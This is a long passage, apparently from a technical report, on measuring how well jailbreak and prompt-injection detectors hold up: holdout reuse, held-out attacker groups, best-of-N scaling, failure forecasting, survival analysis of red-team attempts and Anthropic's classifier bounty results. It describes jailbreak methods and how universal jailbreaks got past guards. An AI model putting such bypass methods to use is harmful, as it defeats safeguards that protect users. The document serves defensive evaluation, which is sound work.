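This formula no longer applies once the company uses earlier scores to design the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the bias can become. A contestant in a machine-learning competition submits random guesses for the hidden labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each kept guess matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 200 test items and 100 submissions, the best single guess would score about 59%, but the vote would score about 65%. On new data, both would score 50%. The bias grows with √(k/n), much faster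 than the logarithm above.

An analyst can overfit to a holdout set without cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an ordinary analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 holdout items and 10,000 features, all pure noise. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It was over 63% accurate on the holdout data, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

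### Limiting what each test reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst has full access to the training data and can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a detector's error. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout data.
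2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single test item can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst can't fit a detector to individual items. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true average until the analyst has overfitted to the training data as many times as the budget allows. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their simulation, Thresholdout removed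 the false 63%.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires far more data than most security teams have. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of five points at 95% confidence, the theorem's constants require about 55 million holdout items. If the company had fixed all 100 detectors in advance, it would need only 1,659. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution with a few hundred attacks, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee at that size.

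Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, estimates only how good the best submission so far is. If a new submission beats the previous best by at least a set step, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A contestant who submits random guesses therefore can't find out which of them were slightly better than chance.

With a step of 0.1, the best score can improve only about ten times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible answer sequences, so Blum and Hardt can apply Hoeffding's bound to every submission that could occur in any of them. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound is also too weak for small sets. With 100 submissions and 200 attacks, it allows an error of more than 50 percentage points for any step size.

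A practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Blum and Hardt ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the method does no harm in an honest contest. The method is less effective against people with several accounts, because each account gets its own sequence of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a company in which five teams each track their own best score and then share what they learn.

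Both proofs assume that the test items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and show that the reported score stays close to the average over that distribution. Of the three parts of the gap described in the first section, they limit only the sampling error when developers reuse a test set, not drift or attackers' responses. If the 200 attacks come from last year's mail, even a perfectly protected test estimates only how well the detector would do on last year's mail.

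### When the test is an attacker

Developers can overfit to an automated attacker in the same way. Suppose the company runs one attack program against its detector every week and trains on whatever gets through. After ten weeks, the attack success rate has fallen from 60% to 5%. The detector may have become better at recognising injections in general, or it may have learned only the patterns in that program's attacks. New attacks from the same program would mostly fail in either case, so they can't show which happened. One image detector that Carlini and Wagner examined would have passed such a test, but it failed against an attack designed to evade it.

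Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built a system of this kind and took some care over the split. Their attacker has a pool of jailbreak strategies that grows from 50 to 200, and their guard model trains for 20 rounds on attacks made against its latest version. They kept several things apart:

- The harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench played no part in finding or selecting strategies.
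- The requests used to select strategies came from a third collection, and those used to train the guard came from a fourth.
- Some attack families, which they defined by mechanism instead of wording, played no part in developing the attacker or training the guard. They combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 held-out requests, then removed near-duplicates by similarity search and by hand.

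The guard labelled 54% of attacks from the reserved families as safe at the 50-strategy stage, and 26% at the 200-strategy stage. A guard trained against an attacker that never grew beyond 50 strategies still missed 49%. This is good evidence that training against a growing attacker helps with unfamiliar families. But 26% is far more than the 5% of harmful prompts that the final guard missed on average across nine public benchmarks.

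The reserved attacks were also static: Qi and colleagues generated them once and didn't adapt them to any guard. In another test, they let each saved version of the attacker adapt to each saved version of the guard, with up to 60 queries per request. The attacker version with 150 strategies got 84% of requests past the guard saved at the 50-strategy stage. That test has adaptive attacks but no new families, since the guard and the attacker developed together. Neither test used an attacker from outside the project that has unfamiliar methods and adapts to the final guard. Such an attacker's success rate would probably be well above 26%.

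Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, held out much less. Their guard is a small language model that flags unusual prompts and then trains on them. They used ten types of jailbreak, including well-known role-play templates, Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu. For each type, they kept 50 prompts for testing and updated the guard on the rest, one prompt at a time. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates.

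The held-out prompts contain different harmful requests from those in the updates but use the same template or encoding. The result therefore measures how quickly the guard learns a type of attack once someone has used it, not how well it would handle an eleventh type. Yang and colleagues also built this test from only the 992 of 1,050 prompts that the system had flagged as unusual. The other 58 are the most likely to cause trouble in use, because the guard would never train on them.

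The harmless prompts in the test are also a problem. After the updates, Yang and colleagues checked the guard on 954 ordinary English prompts, of which 314 were safe. Because none of the safe prompts were in Base64 or Zulu, a guard that had learned to block all Zulu would score no worse on this test. Qi and colleagues avoided this by applying their attacker's disguises to harmless requests too. When they left these disguised harmless requests out of training, the share of harmless prompts allowed through on one difficult benchmark fell from 80% to 59%.

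### Splitting attackers into two groups

The email company can divide its attackers into a development group and a final group, much as it divides its data. It uses the development group as often as it likes, for both training and testing, but uses the final group only to test a finished version.

| What to divide | Development group | Final group |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attackers | A search program that runs every week | A program with a different method and a different underlying language model |
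| People | The company's own testers | Outsiders who haven't read the testers' reports |
| Attack families | Hidden text, role-play, forged system messages | Encoded text, instructions spread over several emails |
| Attackers' goals | Forwarding invoices | Changing payment details, deleting mail |
| Scoring | The judge model used in training | A different judge model, with people checking its decisions |

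Related attackers belong in the same group. Two programs that use the same language model to write attacks may produce similar wording even if their search methods differ, and a tester who moves from one group to the other will reuse their favourite techniques. The judges used for scoring also need to be split, because a defence, like an attack, can learn to satisfy a particular judge.

The final group should adapt its attacks to the frozen defence, under the protocol in the previous section. If it finds a serious weakness, the company should get the details so that it can fix the problem. But those attackers then join the development group, and the next version needs new ones. A company that expects four releases a year should therefore not use all its outside testers on the first.

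The drawback of reserving a strong attacker is that the defence can't learn from it. With several attackers, the company can train against all but one, test with the one left out, and repeat for each. It can then release a version trained against all of them. As with leave-one-family-out, these scores measure the training method, not the released version. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on which attacker is reserved. In Jain and colleagues' contests, GPT-5.4 was a much weaker attacker than Claude Opus 4.6, so a final group with only GPT-5.4 would have been too easy.

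### Sealed sets and staged contests

Competition organisers have long experience with keeping test data unseen. In the usual Kaggle format, contestants receive the test inputs without the labels. Part of the test set determines the public ranking during the contest, and the rest determines the final ranking. This protects the final ranking from repeated submissions, but contestants can still study the inputs.

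In a stricter design, defenders submit software instead of answers, and the organisers run it on hidden test data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA did this in TrojAI, a multi-round programme on detecting backdoors in neural networks. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge also ran contestants' programs on hidden videos. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), a survey, reports that 2,114 teams took part.

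*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes two test sets. The public set, used to rank teams during the contest, contained only videos made by the organisers, showing people who didn't appear in the training data. The hidden set had 10,000 videos, including some from outside the project, both real and deepfaked, and more of the organisers' own, showing other new people. Because the hidden set differed in both ways, a single score on it can't separate overfitting to the public set from failure to generalise to another source.

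Only 60% of the scores on the hidden set were at least as good as the score for answering "50% likely to be fake" every time. The measure was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the models behind the other 40% weren't necessarily wrong more often than random guessing, but they were overconfident on unfamiliar videos. Teams that did well on the public set also tended to do well on the hidden one, so the public ranking was informative even where its scores were too optimistic.

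The hidden videos were still static, since nobody had made them to defeat the contestants' detectors. *DFGC 2021* (2021) reports on a later contest in which people also submitted fakes, including adversarial attacks and fakes made with new methods. The two best models from the earlier challenge did well on that challenge's videos, poorly on deepfakes collected from outside, and worst on the fakes from the new contest. Keeping a test set hidden prevents reuse from inflating scores, but measuring how detectors handle new attacks requires people to make those attacks.

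Staged contests can include such people by letting attackers and defenders take turns. But results from different stages are hard to compare. In the email-assistant contest mentioned earlier, the share of submissions that fully succeeded was more than twice as high in one stage as in the other. If the defences, participants and feedback all change between stages, organisers can't credit a difference like this to the defences. They can make comparison easier by including the same defence in every stage.

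### Public prompts and newly written ones

Anyone can train on a public benchmark, either deliberately or by collecting web text that includes it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

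Besides being older, the public set contains about 500 benign prompts, compared with ten in the new set, so a model that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set. Young's other figures are enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The last two columns give ranges because the result depends on how many of the ten new benign prompts a model let through.

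| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The fall is real and very large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. LlamaGuard-3-8B flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its reported 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the missing benign prompts.

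Young suggests that the best models may have trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many present a request as business or research, and one published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A guard that lets this question through has arguably made no mistake. Isolating the effect of contamination would require new prompts that match the public ones in style, topic and difficulty. If accuracy still fell sharply on those, memorisation would be the likely cause.

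The cause may not matter much to a buyer, since Qwen3Guard's 91% doesn't carry over to requests phrased this way. But a developer needs to know the cause, because removing leaked prompts from the training data won't help a model that has never learned to recognise a harmful request in business language.

### Stored attacks lose force

Attacks in a sealed set can also stop working when nobody has looked at them and the defence hasn't changed. The software around many open language models inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the same test sends a slightly different input every day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, varying only the date. At the original date, all 786 succeeded again, with identical answers. At eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15% to 32% failed.

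A company that replayed these attacks after installing a new filter could therefore measure a fall in the attack success rate from 100% to 68% even if the filter did nothing. The effect was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where 10% to 16% of 472 stored successes failed when replayed. It also varied by attack family. Across the eight dates, the survival rate ranged from 58% to 93% for DeepInception and from 81% to 93% for ReNeLLM.

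Part of the reason is selection. People store attacks because they worked, and some worked only narrowly, so almost any small change to the input will make a few fail. Other attacks failed narrowly on the first day, so nobody stored them, and some of these would presumably succeed on another day. Zahran and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which they hadn't selected by outcome, and found no significant change in refusals at any of the eight dates.

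Although 54% of the stored jailbreaks failed on at least one of the eight dates, only 2.5% failed on all of them, so an attacker who can try again on another day will usually succeed. The low success rate on a single later date makes the system look safer than it is.

The remedy is to fix the date and record it with the results. None of the eleven widely used evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined does this by default. A company should also rerun the stored attacks on the undefended system, on the same day and with the same settings, and count only the attacks that still work on that system. New model versions and changes to the system prompt probably have similar effects, and the same comparison accounts for them.

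### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A test set that outsiders can't see is difficult to criticise. Researchers found the near-duplicates, mislabelled prompts and unrepresentative benign data described in earlier sections largely because they could examine the data or read a detailed description. Young's comparison gives the counts, so readers can discover the effect of the missing benign prompts. But Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how many of the new prompts are really harmful.

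Publishing a test set also has drawbacks. *DFGC 2021* announces the release of most of its test fakes as a held-out set for future detectors. Once the fakes are public, developers can train on them, and some defences now search for new attack collections automatically. A published attack set may also help attackers, though this matters less if the attacks are already circulating.

Without releasing the full set of attacks, the company can publish how it collected them, how many belong to each family, the benign sources, the scoring rules and a few examples from each group. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file before testing begins. This short code would no longer match if anyone changed the file, so outsiders can later confirm that the company didn't drop attacks that made it look bad. An independent organisation can hold the file, check the labels and run the tests,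 which also keeps the developers from seeing the attacks. When the company retires the set, it can release it in full so that outsiders can check the old scores for errors.

A company can keep its final test set sealed even if it publishes its detector or lets outsiders query it freely. Outsiders will then find attacks that the sealed set lacks, and the sealed set will provide a score that the company couldn't tune for. Keeping the detector secret and reporting its score on a public benchmark is much easier, but gives a buyer the least information.

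## Extrapolating from a test to many attempts

Even a perfectly sealed test set gives only a rate, such as the share of attempts that get past the detector, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Suppose each attempt on the email company's detector has an independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

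1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. Over 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

A test in which every attack fails doesn't rule this out. If the detector stops all 1,000 attacks in a test, p could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The same holds for a test of any n attacks followed by n more attempts, because the upper limit on p is the value at which n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time.

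### Repeated attempts, hard targets and learning

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In each of the invented cases below, the first attempt against a randomly chosen target has a 0.1% chance of success, but the assumption fails in a different way.

| Case | Success within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal chances | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
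| Batches of ten attempts succeed or fail together | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Difficulty varies smoothly between targets | 8.6% | 39% | 73% |
| 1% of targets have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The chance rises by 0.1 points after every 100 failures | 9.5% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Correlated attempts amount to fewer independent ones. At the extreme, if an attacker sends the same message 1,000 times to a detector with no randomness, the chance of success stays at 0.1%. For tests on language models, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts on each target and reporting the median across targets. A value far below 1 means that many attempts were repeats. A value near 1 is weaker evidence of independence, because differently worded attacks from one family can still fail for the same reason.

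Differences in difficulty also lower the share of targets that an attacker breaks, because the easy ones fall early and the hard ones remain. (The smooth case uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 399.6.) This gives little protection if the attacker can choose targets. Where 1% of targets are weak, an attacker who knows which ones they are has a better than even chance of success after seven attempts.

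An attacker who learns from earlier attempts, by contrast, needs fewer of them. In the last case, the attacker reaches a 63% chance of succeeding at least once after about 400 attempts instead of 1,000. Evaluators can't detect this from the success rate on first attempts, as Jain and colleagues' multi-round contests showed.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A popular product receives far more inputs than its developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test, even when no test query caused a failure.

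They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single harmless answer doesn't reveal whether that probability is one in 1,000 or one in a billion, but many sampled answers can, and so can the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. For n deployment queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they define two main risks:

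- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of the n probabilities.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer if each query gets one answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one attack query succeeds can be high even when the most dangerous query has only a tiny chance of success. If 100,000 independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

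The forecast of the worst-query risk takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. The rank of a score gives an estimate of S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher. For the top score, this is about 1/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
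5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability.

The simulation of aggregate risk draws n probabilities at random, taking those for ordinary queries from the test data and those for rarer queries from the line.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

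Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. −log p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line implies that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is therefore 0.2% in a deployment of 10,000 queries, 1.7% in one of 100,000 and 6.5% in one of a million.

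To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, so the longest forecasts were for deployments almost three orders of magnitude larger than the test. In most experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate.

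The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. For a safety decision, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A single forecast therefore needs a wide margin of error. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

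Estimating a small elicitation probability well by sampling takes many answers, tens of thousands for a probability of one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They draw answers from a copy of the model altered to be less safe, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the elicitation probability of one wording is a poor predictor of another's.

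### Two decisive assumptions

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The adversaries in their misuse experiments were also non-adaptive, because the language model wrote its queries from a fixed instruction without knowing how the target had answered earlier ones. The forecast therefore extends a test to more queries of the same kind, but doesn't estimate how attackers would respond to the detector, which is a separate part of the gap described in the first section. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and suggest updating the forecast from live traffic after release.

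The shared distribution is a demanding assumption by itself. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

Forecast error consists of noise, which affects every model, and parts that depend on the model. One of these is curvature. If log S bends at high scores, the forecast can be too high or too low. Another is a rare, dangerous kind of query that appears in the deployment but happens to be missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. For example, if one injection in 50,000 spreads its instructions over several emails, a test of 1,000 injections has a 98% chance of containing none, while a deployment with a million injections would contain about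 20. If the detector is weak against these, a line fitted to the other kinds won't reflect that weakness.

No method of fitting the line can make the extrapolation reliable if the scores of common queries carry little information about the scores of rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

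Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But they tested it only on kinds of input covered in training, so it isn't a remedy for an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Success against the number of attempts

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst result from many queries will be. Other researchers take a fixed list of targets, such as 100 things an attacker might want the email assistant to do, and measure the share an attacker achieves within N attempts per target.

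Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. The success rate rose with the number of attempts, N, and its negative logarithm roughly followed a power law, a·N^(−b). From the first 1,000 attempts, they forecast the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, although the forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

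The chance that a single target survives N independent attempts falls exponentially with N, but the average over all targets can still follow a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average falls more slowly because a few very hard targets make up a growing share of those that survive.

It follows that a forecast should model how difficulty varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the targets' success rates and use it to extend the result of n attempts to a larger number N:

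share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution. If 40% of targets are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this method had an average error of 1.66 points at 1,000 attempts. Putting each target's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N instead gave an average error of 12.04 points. That calculation treats every target that survived the first 100 attempts as unbreakable.

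The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. One of Feng and colleagues' attacks was less successful than another at one attempt but more successful at fifteen. Differences between models can also grow. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 answers per request, the figures were 74.0% and 63.9%, respectively.

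Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed power law. The exponent kept rising with the number of attempts in experiments on small open models, so a forecast with a constant exponent would underestimate later success. Feng and colleagues' results fit this, since nine of their twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Biroli also attributes a reported late acceleration in success to small test sets, because once an attack has broken nearly every target, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one. This model covers only random variations, not attacks that learn from earlier attempts.

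Scoring mistakes accumulate over many attempts too. If an automated judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of targets will appear broken after 10,000 attempts even if no attack worked. When people checked a sample of the answers in Biroli's study, they agreed with 14% of one judge's harmful verdicts and 79% of another's. This is another reason to check successes by hand, particularly the one that ended each run.

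### Time to the first break

Attackers often stop before they succeed, and a plain success rate doesn't show how long they tried. Medical researchers use survival analysis to deal with the same problem when patients leave a study early. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to attacks on AI agents, counting the strategies an attacker tries before the first jailbreak. If none of the permitted strategies works, the target is recorded as *censored*, meaning that it withstood at least that many strategies.

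Suppose the email company hires ten testers with one goal each and a limit of 20 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Talokar and colleagues use, updates the share of goals still unbroken only when a tester succeeds. It multiplies the previous share by the fraction of testers still working who did not succeed at that moment.

| Hour | What happens | Testers still trying just before | Share unbroken afterwards |
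|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One succeeds | 10 | 90% |
| 3 | One gives up | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | One succeeds | 8 | 79% |
| 6 | Two give up | 7 | 79% |
| 10 | One succeeds | 5 | 63% |
| 20 | Four reach the limit | 4 | 63% |

The estimated chance of a break within 20 hours is 37%. Counting the three people who gave up as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 43%. The 37% estimate assumes that they would have been as likely to succeed as those who carried on, which is doubtful because people tend to quit when they are making no progress. The company can also report a lower limit of 30%, which assumes that none of the three would have succeeded by hour 20, and an upper limit of 60%, which assumes that all of them would have.

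Leaving out unbroken targets makes a defence look weaker than it is. For one model in Biroli's study, excluding the targets with too few successes to fit individually would have roughly doubled the estimated typical chance of success per attempt.

The horizontal axis should show whatever limits the attacker. Attempts are the natural unit if the company blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages, and hours work well when the attackers are human experts. For automated attacks, money is usually better, because an attacker can rent more machines and finish sooner. A curve in dollars should be dated, since the price of running a model changes.

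Talokar and colleagues summarise a curve by adding up the cumulative share of targets broken after each strategy. If an attacker breaks 40% of targets with the first of ten strategies and no more after that, the sum is 4.0. If it breaks the same 40% only with the tenth strategy, the sum is 0.4, even though the final success rate is the same.

They also estimate *hazard ratios*. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. A ratio of 0.5 between a system with a detector and one without would mean that the detector halves this chance at every step. A falling hazard suggests that only hard targets are left or that attackers have run out of ideas, while a rising one suggests that attackers are learning. These effects can cancel out, so a steady hazard doesn't prove that attempts are independent.

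*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach and estimates, for each prompt, a minimum number of answers before the first unsafe one. It combines survival analysis with conformal prediction, a method of setting error margins from past data.

### When somebody finds a new method

These curves can forecast what more of the same effort will achieve against the same defence and similar targets. The best evidence is for forecasts at about ten times the tested number of attempts. The curves can also help a developer decide how much testing to pay for. But however well they fit, they can't forecast the effect of a new method. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random variations with another known technique, the number of attempts needed for 74% success against one model fell from 6,000 to 274.

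A published bypass can produce a similar jump for every attacker at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this using two curves of success against time, one with safeguards and one without, and assumptions about how many people attack and how long each one persists. On a chosen day, somebody releases a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for almost any request. Attackers keep the progress they have made but move to the no-safeguards curve. If 30 hours with safeguards and one hour without them both give a 5% chance of success, an attacker who has worked for 30 hours when the jailbreak is released continues from the one-hour point.

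The email company can do a rougher version of this calculation. Suppose the company estimates from its curve that 2% of attackers will succeed before the next update, compared with 60% if there were no detector. If there is also a 10% chance that a general bypass is available throughout that period, the expected share of attackers who succeed is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%. The bypass accounts for six of those percentage points. More testing with the same attacks would make the 2% more precise, but the company has to estimate the 10% from other evidence, such as how often people have found general bypasses for similar detectors.

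## Held-out scores compared with what happened after release

The company could check a forecast like this only by waiting to see how many attackers got through. Few developers have published both a score from before release and a record of what happened later. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail for language models. Both companies report on their own products.

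### Anthropic's public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two detectors that guard a Claude model. One screens the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Language models generated much of the detectors' training data from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

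For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training data. Claude refused 14% of these attempts by itself and over 95% with the detectors. The 95% figure is probably a little high, because they chose the detector thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection, subject to limits on false positives. The attempts also concern only ten questions, so they provide less information than 5,681 attempts on different questions would.

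In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack such a system for a week. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the detectors during the challenge, and a week is too short for much drift, so these failures came from people adapting to the system.

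The 95% and the four successes measure different things. In the automated test, an attempt succeeded if it got a harmful answer to one question, even one that covered only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer. About 4.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 300,000 interactions would have produced some 13,000 successes. But Sharma and colleagues had kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training for the test, and most messages in a public challenge are probably much weaker. Passing the challenge also took eight detailed answers instead of one.

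The challenge results would look far worse for the defence if getting one answer counted as a successful attack. Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, which seems to be everyone in its count. By that measure, the system would have failed against all of them, compared with about 1% when an attacker must get the full set of answers.

In an earlier test, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype and counted only universal jailbreaks, which had to work on all ten test questions, as failures. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. In nine of the 113 reports from that test, attackers got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable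 help with nearly every step of a long process. If their most successful attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. This argument is weaker if the attacker can look up the missing steps elsewhere.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in an estimated 4,720 hours, but it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Its better record may also be luck. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

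One report on the prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software around the detector. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the detector, but a real attacker would have received the extra text. A held-out test of the detector alone could not have found the fault.

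### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

The successor system has a longer record. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack four systems and compared the results. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The "exchange" system evaluates each answer together with its question, which makes coded answers easier to recognise. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger detector. The production system's first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. When the probe flags an exchange, the system averages the probe's score with a second detector's. The 95% intervals in the table assume that discoveries are independent.

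| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to establish how the systems rank. If it were as easy to break as the previous-generation system, there would be a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous-generation system, and chance would produce a difference that large a little under 5% of the time. That is fair evidence of progress, although the systems guarded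 different Claude models, and the bounties and questions changed partway through.

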